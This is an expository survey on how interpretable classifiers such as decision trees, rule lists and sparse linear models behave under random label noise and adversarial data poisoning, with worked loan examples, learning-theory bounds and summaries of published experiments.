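# Interpretable Machine-Learning Models under Label Corruption and Bilevel Data Poisoning

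## Wrong labels, poisoned data and models that people can read

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples, and some of the labels may be wrong because annotators make mistakes, guess badly on ambiguous cases, or rely on sensors that fail. Sometimes a person corrupts the training data on purpose, which is called data poisoning. Doing this effectively requires solving a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning one optimisation problem nested inside another, because the damage from any change depends on the model the victim trains on the changed data.

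Interpretable models are classifiers whose structure a person can read, such as the splits in a decision tree, the rules in a list or the weights in a short formula. Lenders, hospitals and criminal courts use them. These models learn their rules from training data, so wrong labels can produce wrong rules. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on whether the label errors are random or chosen by an attacker.

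### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised classification, a learning algorithm takes a training set of examples, each an input paired with a label, and returns a model that predicts the labels of new inputs. For example, a hypothetical bank has records of 100 past loans. Each record lists features of the borrower, such as income, debt and missed payments in the previous year, and is labelled "repaid" or "defaulted". Thirty borrowers had missed two or more payments, and 25 of them defaulted. Of the other 70, the five with debts above half a year's income defaulted and the remaining 65 repaid.

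Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls empirical risk minimisation the most important paradigm for learning. The algorithm selects, from the models available to it, one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Suppose the bank is choosing between two rules. The strict rule refuses anyone with two or more missed payments and anyone with heavy debts, while the lenient rule considers only missed payments. The strict rule misclassifies five of the 100 loans and the lenient rule misclassifies ten, so empirical risk minimisation selects the strict rule.

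If three of the five heavily indebted defaulters are wrongly labeled "repaid", the strict rule makes eight errors on these labels and the lenient rule makes seven. The algorithm therefore selects the lenient rule, which will misclassify twice as many future applicants as the strict rule if they resemble the past ones.

The bank would usually check its model on a test set, a group of examples held back from training. If the test labels contain the same errors in the same proportions, the lenient rule scores 93% and the strict rule 92%, so the bank wrongly concludes that it chose well. Diochnos therefore distinguishes "risk", a model's error rate against the true labels, from "disagreement rate", its error rate against labels from a source that may be faulty. Clean test accuracy, the share of correct predictions on test examples whose labels are right, measures robustness regardless of what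 happened to the training data. The strict rule scores 95% on this measure and the lenient rule 90%.

### Models with a readable structure

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. They distinguish this from explaining a black box, where a second method approximates the reasoning of a model that nobody can follow directly. A model's size matters as well as its form, since a tree with a thousand leaves is unreadable. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that there is no universal agreement on what counts as interpretable, but that researchers generally accept trees, rules, scores and regression models as comprehensible when they have few parameters.

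A decision tree is a branching series of tests on the features. To build one, the standard algorithm tries every feature and threshold and keeps the split that leaves the labels in the resulting groups least mixed. A common measure of mixing, as the software library scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* guide explains, is Gini impurity:

$$H = \sum_k p_k (1 - p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the group, and $H$ is zero when all the labels agree. For the bank's 70 repaid and 30 defaulted loans, $H$ is 0.42. Splitting them at two missed payments lowers the size-weighted average of $H$ over the two groups to about 0.18. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each group, and in the group of 70 loans it finds the debt threshold that separates five loans from the other 65. In each final group, or leaf, the tree predicts the majority label of the training examples. With no further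 splits, this tree is the same as the strict rule.

This search is greedy: it takes the best split at each step and, as Rudin and colleagues point out, never goes back to fix a bad one. On the classic test problem Monk 2, they show a greedy tree with 16 leaves and 69.44% test accuracy, and a tree with nine leaves and 73.15% from an algorithm that optimises the whole tree at once. According to the scikit-learn guide, small variations in the data can also produce a completely different tree, and a handful of changed labels is one such variation.

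A rule list is an ordered series of if-then statements in which the first rule that applies makes the prediction. The bank's would be: if two or more missed payments, refuse; else if debt above half a year's income, refuse; else approve. The order matters because each rule applies only to applicants who matched none of the earlier ones. Every rule list is a one-sided decision tree. Some learning methods build the list greedily, while others, such as CORELS, search for the best possible ordering of a fixed set of candidate rules.

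A sparse linear model multiplies a few features by weights, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold; all other features have a weight of zero. With small whole-number weights, it becomes a scoring system, whose users need only add, subtract and multiply a few numbers, according to *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013). The bank could write the strict rule in this third form by giving two points for each missed payment and three for heavy debt, and refusing anyone with three points or more.

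Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) are also linear models, and differ mainly in the loss they minimise in training. Much of the research on poisoning concerns them. They are readable only when their features are few and meaningful. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argues that linear models are not always easier to understand than neural networks. With too many features, a person can no longer work through the calculation, and with heavily engineered features, the individual weights lose their meaning. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained both kinds of model on small images of handwritten digits and clothing, with 784 pixel values as the features. Nobody can understand a decision by reading hundreds of pixel weights, so results like theirs are only indirect evidence of how readable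 linear models behave.

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that makes its predictions from named concepts. In the notation of *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the prediction is $f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns an input $x$, such as an X-ray, into concepts such as "bone spurs present", and $f$ predicts the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. The standard version needs labels for both the concepts and the final answer, and either set can contain errors. Its readability is also the most doubtful of the four. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. The concept values can also carry extra information about the answer, which $f$ comes to rely on. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that this problem, called leakage, makes it unsafe to take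 the concepts at face value. One proposed remedy is to force each concept to be either yes or no.

### Three patterns of random error

Label noise is random when chance determines which labels are wrong. The noise rate, $\eta$, is the probability that a label is wrong. Theorists classify noise by what this probability depends on.

Symmetric noise has the same rate for every example. If a clerk at the bank mistypes 3% of outcomes, regardless of the borrower or the true outcome, then $\eta = 0.03$. Theory papers on two-class problems call this random classification noise and assume a rate below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information.

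Under class-dependent noise, the rate of wrong labels depends on the true label. For example, the bank might sell its bad loans to a collection agency and mark them "closed", and an import script might then change some of the "closed" entries to "repaid". Defaults would then be mislabeled as repayments far more often than the reverse. Each true class has its own rate, $\eta_+$ or $\eta_-$, and the usual condition is that the two add up to less than one. As Diochnos notes, either one alone may therefore exceed one half.

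Feature-dependent noise has a rate $\eta(x)$ that varies with the input. For example, labelers will make more mistakes on borderline cases, where two borrowers with nearly identical records may belong to different classes. Under Massart noise, $\eta(x)$ stays below some fixed bound under one half for every input. Tsybakov noise also allows rates arbitrarily close to one half, provided that inputs with such high rates are rare enough.

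Applied papers often use other terms, borrowed from the statistics of missing data: labels are "noisy completely at random", "noisy at random" or "noisy not at random". Symmetric noise is always "completely at random", but definitions of the other two terms differ. In the older scheme of Frénay and Verleysen, random errors that depend on the features are "not at random". Diochnos classifies them as "at random" and reserves "not at random" for adversarial errors.

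### Who picks the examples, and is there a budget?

Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning in two ways. A random process determines which examples noise affects, whereas an attacker chooses which examples to poison. The attacker also has a fixed budget of changes, known in advance, while noise occurs as the data arise and has no set total.

The loan records show how much the choice of examples matters. Symmetric noise at a rate of 3% changes three of the 100 labels on average. The majority in the small leaf of heavily indebted borrowers changes only if at least three of its five labels flip, and the chance of that is about 1 in 3,900. A dishonest employee who can change three labels can pick three in that leaf and reliably lower clean test accuracy by five points.

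These tests are a convention. Earlier theorists sometimes treated poisoning as an extreme kind of noise, and the names in the literature reflect that. In "malicious classification noise", chance determines which labels can be tampered with, and an adversary then chooses what those labels become. This is still noise under Diochnos's tests. "Nasty classification noise" is poisoning, despite its name, because the adversary selects which examples to change.

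The opposite confusion is more common, and many papers call random label flips a "label-flipping attack". Khan and Abusaqer describe label flipping as one of their two attacks, but they selected 5%, 10% or 20% of the training examples uniformly at random and gave each a random wrong label. Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, describe an adversarial attack on malware classifiers, but they also flipped a set percentage of labels at random within each class. The fixed percentage in both experiments resembles an attacker's budget, but because the examples were picked at random, both experiments test random label noise.

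A model that withstands random label flips may still fail under flips chosen by an attacker. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, cites work by Xiao and colleagues showing that random flips can do far less damage than the best-chosen flips. Finding the best flips is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, and attackers use approximations. An experiment with chosen flips may therefore still understate the worst case.

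### What an attacker wants, can change and knows

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, powers and knowledge. Without one, a claim that a classifier is robust to poisoning has no definite meaning.

Indiscriminate poisoning, as Cinà and colleagues call it, aims to lower a model's overall accuracy. A rival may use it to make the bank's model useless, and clean test accuracy directly measures the rival's success. Targeted poisoning aims to change particular predictions. For example, an applicant who expects a refusal may want only their own loan approved. Clean test accuracy can stay almost the same when this attack succeeds, so a test for it has to check the targeted prediction itself. Backdoor poisoning teaches a model to give a wrong answer whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image.

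What an attacker can change depends on their position. An employee with access to the outcome column can change labels without changing features, which is label flipping in the strict sense. A borrower can misstate income on a form but cannot control the label that the bank records later. Poisoning that alters only features, usually by amounts too small to notice, is called "clean-label" because every label still looks correct to someone checking it. A fraud ring might instead add points by taking out dozens of small loans with odd characteristics and repaying them all. For all these methods, the budget limits the number or share of examples the attacker can alter or add. Cinà and colleagues class up to 10% of the training set as a small amount of poisoning and up to 30% as medium. For a bank with a million records, the "small" class includes attacks on up to 100,000 loans, far more than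 most insiders could alter.

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the training data, the type of model and the details of its training. This is often unrealistic, but it is useful as a worst case because a defence that holds there should hold against anyone with the same powers and less information. A black-box attacker lacks some of that knowledge. In most black-box poisoning attacks in the literature, the attacker trains a surrogate model on similar data, such as public loan records, computes the corruption that would harm the surrogate most, and adds it to the real training set. Such attacks often transfer to the real model.

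## What can be proved about random and chosen label errors

Given enough data, empirical risk minimisation finds the best available model under symmetric label noise, even when almost half the labels are wrong. A much smaller share of chosen errors can prevent this, however much data there is. Both results have been proved, but few practical algorithms minimise empirical risk exactly, so greedy trees and linear models need separate proofs.

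### Symmetric noise keeps the ranking of models

Suppose a rule $h$ misclassifies a share $R(h)$ of applicants, judged against their true outcomes, and each recorded outcome is wrong with probability $\eta$. The rule disagrees with a record in two cases. Either the record is right and the rule is wrong, which has probability $(1-\eta)R(h)$, or the record is wrong and the rule is right, which has probability $\eta(1-R(h))$. The expected disagreement rate is the sum:

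$$R_\eta(h) = (1-\eta)R(h) + \eta\,(1-R(h)) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,R(h)$$

When the noise rate is below one half, the factor $1-2\eta$ is positive, so a rule with a lower true risk also has a lower expected disagreement rate. Diochnos credits this result to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, who proposed the model of symmetric noise in 1988. The result holds even if every available rule makes some errors. The bank's strict rule errs on 5% of applicants and its lenient rule on 10%. At 20% noise, the expected disagreement rate is 23% for the strict rule and 26% for the lenient rule, and at 40% noise the rates are 41% and 42%.

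The order survives, but the gap between the rules shrinks from five points to one, and a smaller gap takes more data to detect. Angluin and Laird worked out how much more for a finite set $H$ of rules that includes a perfect one. Call a rule bad if its true risk is $\varepsilon$ or more. On noisy records, a bad rule's expected disagreement rate exceeds that of the perfect rule by at least $\varepsilon(1-2\eta)$. If the sample estimates every rule's rate to within half of that gap, no bad rule can come out ahead. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that one estimate strays further, and adding up this chance over all the rules gives a sufficient number of examples:

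$$m \;\geq\; \frac{2\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}$$

With this many examples, any rule that minimises disagreements with the noisy records has a true risk below $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of examples is proportional to $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, which is about 2.8 at 20% noise, 25 at 40% and 2,500 at 49%.

For example, the bank might describe each applicant by 20 yes-or-no conditions and consider every rule of the form "approve if all the conditions on this list hold". There are $2^{20}$ possible lists, or about a million. For a true risk below 5% with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 39,000 examples at 20% noise and 351,000 at 40%. The number of rules matters much less because it enters only through a logarithm. A 21st condition doubles the number of rules but adds only about 1,500 examples at 20% noise. These figures are pessimistic, since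 Laird later proved a bound that grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Models with real-valued weights are infinite in number, so for them the VC dimension, a measure of a model class's flexibility, replaces the logarithm.

The bank can minimise disagreements without knowing the noise rate. It needs the rate only to tell when it has enough data, and it can estimate an upper bound on the rate from the records. A perfect rule disagrees with the records at a rate of $\eta$ on average, so in a large sample the lowest disagreement rate of any rule is close to $\eta$. Angluin and Laird's procedure guesses upper bounds of 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, draws a larger sample for each guess, and stops when the guess is safely above the lowest disagreement rate. Diochnos shows that, with high probability, the distance from the resulting bound to one half is at least a quarter of the distance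 from the true rate to one half. Using the bound in the formula therefore multiplies the required sample by at most 16. If no rule is perfect, the best rule's own errors inflate the estimate.

The ranking can change when the noise depends on the true label, because each error then counts with the weight $1-2\eta$ of its own class. Suppose the records show 60% of defaults as repayments but show all repayments correctly. The two noise rates add up to 0.6, within the usual limit of one. But the weight for approving a defaulter is $1-1.2=-0.2$, so this mistake makes a rule appear more accurate. The lenient rule approves the heavily indebted defaulters whom the strict rule refuses, so empirical risk minimisation will select it however many records the bank collects.

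### What an adversary gains from each extra power

Robert Sloan proved that the sample size above is still sufficient under malicious classification noise, where an adversary sets the labels at randomly picked positions and may base its choices on earlier examples. Diochnos's version of the proof starts from a sample with a wrong label at every picked position, which is ordinary symmetric noise. Any other choice of labels restores some of the correct ones. Each restoration removes one disagreement from the perfect rule's total and at most one from a bad rule's total, so the perfect rule's lead never shrinks and the adversary can do no more harm than symmetric noise.

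This argument holds only for a perfect rule, because only a perfect rule benefits from every restored label. Suppose that rule A errs on 5% of applicants, rule B errs on a different 10%, and the adversary may flip labels in a randomly chosen 30% of the records. If the adversary flips only the labels of applicants that B gets wrong, A disagrees with 8% of the records and B with 7%, so the learner selects the worse rule. Symmetric noise at the same rate would leave A ahead by two percentage points. A short readable rule is rarely perfect on real data, so Sloan's theorem offers less protection in practice than it first appears.

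Tolerance falls much further if the adversary can also replace the features at the randomly chosen positions. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee a risk below $\varepsilon$ once the noise rate $\eta$ reaches $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. For a target of 5%, that limit is 4.8%. Suppose that 5% of the bank's applicants have heavy debts, and that two candidate rules differ only on them. At each of these positions, the adversary submits a heavily indebted applicant with the wrong outcome. Correctly labeled examples of such applicants arrive at a rate of $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$ and incorrectly labeled ones at a rate of $\eta$. The two rates are equal at $\eta = \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, and the records then look the same whichever rule is true, however much data is collected.

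If the adversary controlled only the labels, it could mislabel only a share $\eta$ of the heavily indebted applicants who arrived. Because it also controls the features, it can make every example it corrupts a heavily indebted applicant with a false label. The theorem describes the worst case over all populations, so a particular data set may tolerate more corruption.

An attacker who chooses which labels to change can concentrate errors in the same way without touching any features. Diochnos gives an example with rules that depend only on how many of $n$ yes-or-no conditions an applicant meets. Such a rule has one label for each count, so empirical risk minimisation takes a majority vote among the training examples with that count. The attacker selects counts that together cover a share of applicants equal to or slightly above $\varepsilon$, and flips just over half of the labels at each.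 This reverses each majority, so the learned rule is wrong about all of those applicants. The attacker needs to change only slightly more than a share $\varepsilon/2$ of all labels. For example, changing just over 5% of the labels forces an error of at least 10%.

The construction needs enough conditions that no single count covers a large share of applicants, and enough data that every selected count appears in the sample. More data therefore makes this attack more reliable. Under symmetric noise, more data instead helps the learner, because the same majority votes learn the same class of rules at any noise rate below one half if the sample is large enough.

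A decision tree leaf also predicts its majority label, so flipping three labels in the bank's leaf of five makes five correct predictions wrong. In a large leaf, reversing the majority reduces the number of correct predictions by nearly two per chosen flip, even if the leaf is mixed. For example, reversing a 60:40 majority requires changing just over a tenth of the labels and lowers accuracy in that leaf from 60% to 40%.

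### Finding the best rule can be intractable

These guarantees assume that the learner can find the rule with the fewest disagreements. Angluin and Laird proved that this is NP-hard for monotone conjunctions, rules that require every condition on a list to hold, like the bank's million rules above. They encoded a known hard problem, vertex cover, as training data. In vertex cover, the goal is to choose as few points as possible in a network so that every line has a chosen point at one or both ends. Each of the $n$ points becomes a positive example that fails only that point's condition. Each line becomes $n+1$ identical negative examples that fail only the conditions of its two endpoints. For any $k$ up to $n$, a conjunction with at most $k$ disagreements exists exactly when $k$ points can cover the network. A fast way to find the best conjunction would therefore solve vertex cover quickly.

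Diochnos explains that another method can still learn such rules efficiently. On clean data, a learner can start with all the conditions and delete each one that some positive example fails. With noise, a single wrong label could make the learner delete a condition that the true rule needs, so it has to use frequencies from a large sample. Every applicant who fails a needed condition is truly negative, so positive labels occur among these applicants only at the noise rate $\eta$. If some truly positive applicants fail a condition, it does not belong in the rule, and positive labels occur at a higher rate among those who fail it. The learner deletes the conditions with clearly higher rates and never has to search for the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

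Some methods for readable models search for an exact optimum but penalise each extra rule or leaf by a fixed amount to keep the model short. Symmetric noise multiplies differences in error between models by $1-2\eta$ and leaves the penalty unchanged. At 20% noise, the penalty has the same effect as one about 1.7 times as large on clean data, so the search tends to return a shorter model. Most other methods instead grow trees greedily or fit linear models by minimising a smooth substitute for the number of errors.

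### Greedy trees with large nodes

Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, proved that greedy trees withstand symmetric noise if every node holds enough examples. Let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of positive and negative examples at a node. In a large sample, noise changes them to $\eta+(1-2\eta)p$ and $\eta+(1-2\eta)q$. With two classes, Gini impurity equals $2pq$, and multiplying out the noisy shares gives

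$$G_\eta = (1-2\eta)^2\,G + 2\eta(1-\eta)$$

The last term is the same for every group of examples, so it cancels when the algorithm computes the gain of a split, which is the parent's impurity minus the weighted average impurity of its children. Noise therefore multiplies every gain by $(1-2\eta)^2$, which leaves the best split unchanged. The bank's first split, at two missed payments, has a gain of about 0.24 on clean labels, 0.09 at 20% noise and 0.01 at 40%. Ghosh and colleagues found the same factor for the twoing rule, another split criterion. If the algorithm measures impurity by the share of examples in the minority class, gains shrink less, by a factor of $1-2\eta$.

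Entropy, another common measure of impurity, lacks this property. Ghosh and colleagues give a counterexample with two candidate splits of a node in which 30% of the examples are positive. The first split makes two equal halves that are 10% and 50% positive. The second separates 30% of the examples, of which only 1% are positive, from a remainder that is about 42% positive. On clean labels, the second split has the higher entropy gain, at 0.169 bits to 0.147. At 40% noise, the first has the higher gain, at 0.0047 bits to 0.0042. The order changes because entropy gives extra weight to a nearly pure group, and at that noise rate no group is nearly pure in its noisy labels. Under Gini, the first split has the higher gain both with and without the noise. The reversal may be unusual, since Ghosh and colleagues report that entropy mostly chose the same splits with and without noise in their simulations.

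The majority labels of the leaves also stay the same in large samples. Noise changes the difference between the two classes' shares in a leaf from $p-q$ to $(1-2\eta)(p-q)$, which has the same sign. If all the true labels in a leaf agree, feature-dependent noise also leaves the majority label unchanged, provided that every example's noise rate is below one half. Ghosh and colleagues expect that the analysis of splits would carry over to class-dependent noise if the two rates were known, but they did not prove it.

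Together, these results mean that an algorithm with unlimited data learns the same tree from noisy labels as from clean ones. This holds if it stops at a fixed depth, at a minimum number of examples, or when no split has a positive gain. The last rule works less well on finite data, because chance differences between the labels in two groups nearly always give some split a small positive gain. Trees learned from noisy labels therefore tend to grow larger, which makes them harder to read even where their predictions stay correct.

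### Why small leaves fail

The large-sample assumption is hardest to satisfy in a tree's leaves, which contain the fewest examples. Suppose a leaf's true labels all agree and the noise rate is 30%. With one training example, the leaf has a 30% chance of taking the wrong label. With five, it takes the wrong label if three or more flip, which has a probability of about 16%. The probability falls to 1.7% with 25 examples and to about 0.14% with 51. If every leaf in a tree were pure and had five examples, the tree would lose about 16 points of clean test accuracy on average, even if the noise changed none of its splits. Collecting more data does not help if the algorithm uses it to grow more leaves of the same size.

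Mixed leaves need more examples. Ghosh and colleagues proved that a majority is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the leaf has

$$n \;\geq\; \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\rho^2(1-2\eta)^2}$$

examples, where $\rho$ is the difference between the two classes' true shares. At 30% noise and 95% confidence, this is 38 examples for a pure leaf and 150 for a leaf with a 75:25 majority. Their bound for choosing correctly between two splits has the same form, with $\rho$ as the difference in gain, but it is very loose. For a difference of 0.05 in Gini gain at 20% noise, the constants in their proof lead to more than 400,000 examples.

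In the simulations, far fewer training examples were enough. On a two-by-two checkerboard pattern, a tree reached 95% accuracy on clean test data with 400 training examples at 20% noise and with 4,000 at 40%. This is a tenfold increase, and the formula predicts a ninefold one. With 20,000 training examples, trees with very small leaves still lost accuracy, while a minimum of 50 examples per leaf was enough to withstand 30% noise.

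Ghosh and colleagues then compared trees with support vector machines over ten runs, adding noise to the training and validation labels but not the test labels. They required at least 250 examples per leaf on synthetic data and 50 on real data. The table gives some of the average accuracies, in per cent.

| Data | Model | No noise | 20% noise | 30% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, one straight boundary, classes 90:10 | Tree | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
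| Same data | Linear SVM | 99.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Synthetic, one straight boundary, classes 80:20 | Tree | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Same data | Linear SVM | 99.9 | 96.6 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| German credit records | Tree | 72.1 | 72.0 | 68.6 | 65.3 |
| Breast cancer | Tree | 92.4 | 90.5 | 90.6 | 83.7 |
| Splice (DNA sequences) | Tree | 91.4 | 89.8 | 85.7 | 73.6 |

The linear SVM's accuracies of 90% and 80% match the share of the larger class, which suggests that it was predicting that class regardless of the features, even though it had 40,000 examples and a single vertical line solves the problem.

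On all six real data sets in the study, trees lost less than two points of accuracy at 20% noise but between about 6 and 18 points at 40%. On the German credit records, their accuracy at 40% noise was below the 70% that always predicting the larger class would give, although it varied a great deal between runs. SVMs with a curved boundary lost 11 to 24 points on the same six data sets at 40% noise. The data sets have between 683 and about 19,000 examples, so most are far from the large-sample limit.

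Trees also kept at least 97% accuracy on the synthetic data when 40% of one class and 20% of the other had wrong labels. The theorem about splits does not cover this case. But the synthetic classes do not overlap, so most leaves are pure, and the result for pure leaves applies because both error rates are below one half.

### Linear models and convex losses

Linear models can fail in a way that more data does not fix. A linear model computes a score for each example, and the margin is that score multiplied by the true label, +1 or −1. A positive margin means a correct prediction. The 0-1 loss counts the negative margins, but it is hard to minimise, so training usually minimises a convex function of the margin instead. Boosting algorithms do this while building a weighted vote of many simple classifiers. The vote is a linear model whose features are the classifiers' outputs.

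Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied "convex potentials", which are smooth convex losses that never increase with the margin, slope downwards at zero and approach zero for large margins. AdaBoost's exponential loss and the logistic loss both qualify. The paper proves that for every such loss and every symmetric noise rate between zero and one half, there is a data set that some linear rule classifies perfectly, but on which minimising the loss with noisy labels gives a model that is wrong on half the examples.

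The data set has four examples, all positive, with two features each. One is at $(1,0)$, two are at $(\gamma,-\gamma)$ and one is at $(\gamma,5\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is small. The rule "positive if the first feature is positive" classifies all four correctly. With $\gamma = 0.05$, a noise rate of 10% and the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, the weights that minimise the expected loss are about 2.92 and 3.54. The model with these weights misclassifies the two examples at $(0.05,-0.05)$, giving them a score of about −0.03. Its average loss on the noisy labels is 0.541. The best model that uses only the first feature makes no mistakes on the true labels, but its average loss on the noisy labels is higher, at 0.564.

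The wrong labels at $(1,0)$ cause the problem. A first weight large enough to give the other three examples high scores would give $(1,0)$ an enormous score, and the 10% of labels that are wrong there would then add a very large loss. Increasing the second weight can reduce the loss without changing the score at $(1,0)$, because it raises the score of the example at $(\gamma,5\gamma)$ five times as fast as it lowers the scores of the two at $(\gamma,-\gamma)$. Adding a constant term to the model would fix the problem for these data, since every correct label is positive, but it would not help if each example also had a mirror image with a negative label.

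The 0-1 loss escapes because it charges the same amount for every mistake, however confident. On these noisy labels it averages 0.1 for the correct rule and 0.5 for the half-wrong model. More generally, symmetric noise changes the expected loss at margin $z$ from $\phi(z)$ to

$$(1-\eta)\,\phi(z)+\eta\,\phi(-z) = (1-2\eta)\,\phi(z)+\eta\,[\phi(z)+\phi(-z)]$$

For the 0-1 loss, the sum in square brackets always equals one, so the ranking of models does not change. For a convex potential, the sum grows as $z$ moves away from zero, so noise adds a penalty for confident scores. The size of the penalty depends on the loss. AdaBoost's loss grows exponentially as the margin becomes more negative, while LogitBoost's grows roughly linearly (*A more robust boosting algorithm*, 2009). At a margin of −5, the exponential loss is about 148 and the logistic loss is about 5.

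The standard precaution of stopping boosting early does not remove the problem. Long and Servedio show that, after a suitable rotation of the data, the algorithm reaches the bad model in its first round. Capping the sum of the absolute weights, another standard precaution and a common way to obtain a sparse model, does not remove the problem either. For any cap fixed in advance, they construct a data set on which the capped model is wrong on almost half the examples. But on that data set the cap would cause the same mistake with clean labels, so we learn little from this part of the theorem about the harm done by noise.

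Long and Servedio also ran three boosting algorithms on 100 larger data sets, each with 4,000 examples and 21 yes-or-no features, at 10% label noise. A simple majority vote of the features matches every true label. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, a variant with a gentler loss. They designed these data to cause failure, so the figures do not predict the loss of accuracy on ordinary data. The theorem does not cover the SVM's hinge loss, which has a corner and so is not smooth. However, the linear SVM in the simulations by Ghosh and colleagues failed on data that were not designed to make it fail.

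### What restores tolerance in linear models

One remedy is a loss for which $\phi(z)+\phi(-z)$ is constant. In 2015, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson proposed the "unhinged" loss, $1-z$, which is convex and has this property. It is not a convex potential because it becomes negative for large margins. If the length of the weight vector is limited, minimising this loss gives weights that point in the direction of the average of the examples, each multiplied by its label. Symmetric noise multiplies this average by $1-2\eta$, which shortens it without changing its direction, so the predictions stay the same.

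Noise tolerance of this kind does not guarantee accuracy. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) describe a population that a linear rule separates perfectly, but on which the unhinged loss gives 50% error even without noise. Half the examples are at $(\gamma,-2\gamma)$, close to the origin, and the other half are much further away. The distant examples determine the direction of the average, so the model misclassifies all the near ones. Noise does not raise the error, which already equals that of random guessing. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

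Another option is to use a non-convex loss. If the loss levels off for very negative margins, a label that the model confidently contradicts adds little more to the loss than an ordinary mistake. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments that support this claim for BrownBoost, an algorithm designed by Yoav Freund. *A more robust boosting algorithm* reports that its own non-convex method was much more robust than AdaBoost and LogitBoost on the problem suggested by Long and Servedio. These experimental results are not a general guarantee.

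Diochnos cites an efficient algorithm for learning linear rules under Massart noise. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in 2019 that its error, measured against the noisy labels, is at most slightly above the bound on the noise rate. This guarantee is weaker than the one for symmetric noise. If the bound is 20% but most labels are far less likely than that to be wrong, the model may still disagree with nearly 20% of the labels.

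Changing the form of the model can also restore tolerance. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the linear form of the model caused the failure, and that most papers citing Long and Servedio wrongly blamed the convex loss or the boosting procedure. Their boosting algorithm can build either linear models or trees with the same losses. On the four-example data set, its linear models can fail as the theorem predicts, while its trees learn the best possible predictor at any noise rate below one half.

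In the worked example, at 10% noise, the logistic loss at any single point is lowest when the score is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, which correctly predicts a positive label. A tree can put each of the three distinct points in its own leaf and give all of them that score. A linear model has only two weights, so it cannot do this and has to accept a higher loss at some points to lower it at others. Long and Servedio had already noted in 2009 that some boosting algorithms provably tolerate symmetric noise by building branching programs, which resemble trees whose branches can rejoin. The proof by Mansour and colleagues assumes training data that cover every possible input in the right proportions, so it guarantees nothing for a leaf with only a few examples.

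## Experiments that flip training labels at random

When researchers flip a fifth of a training set's labels at random, some classifiers lose less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean test data and others lose more than twenty. The loss depends on the type of model, the number of classes, the size of the training set and the settings that limit how closely the model can fit its data. Published comparisons often omit those settings.

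Many of these comparisons test random forests and boosted trees, which combine the outputs of dozens or hundreds of trees. People cannot follow that combination as they can follow a single tree, so the results are only indirect evidence about interpretable models.

### Two studies that disagree about random forests

Khan and Abusaqer found that random label flips barely affected a random forest. They took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of two ten-class datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They trained each model once at every flip rate, with one fixed random seed. Their forest combined the votes of 100 trees, each of which learned from a random resample of the training examples and considered only a random subset of the features at each split. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent.

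| Data | Model | No flips | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05 | 87.65 | 85.90 | 83.00 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00 | 81.25 | 80.45 | 79.05 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75 | 94.20 | 94.40 | 94.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95 | 81.05 | 79.75 | 77.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65 | 71.50 | 70.05 | 70.65 |
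| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55 | 83.85 | 83.95 | 84.35 |

Flipping 20% of the MNIST training labels lowered accuracy by about seven points for logistic regression, five for the linear SVM and less than one for the forest. With 2,000 test images, an accuracy near 95% has a standard error of about half a point, so the forest's losses are hard to tell from zero. Chance can also explain why the forest did better on Fashion-MNIST with 20% of labels flipped than with 5%.

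The linear models had enough weights to fit wrong labels. Each class's score uses 784 pixel weights, and the training set has only about ten images per weight. A readable linear model with ten weights could not fit individual wrong labels nearly as closely, so it might lose less accuracy, but Khan and Abusaqer did not test one.

Bhargava and Stamp reached the opposite ranking and called the random forest the least robust of their ten models. They used 8,054 samples of Windows malware from seven families, with features based on how often each processor instruction occurs, and flipped between 10% and 100% of the labels in each family. The SVM's accuracy stayed at about 96% until more than 60% of the labels were wrong, and it collapsed only after 70%. The forest's accuracy started at about 98% and declined almost linearly as the share of flipped labels rose to 60%. The paper's introduction describes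 flips in the test set, but its later sections describe flips in the training data. The later sections must be right, because no model could match 96% of the test labels if 60% of them were random errors.

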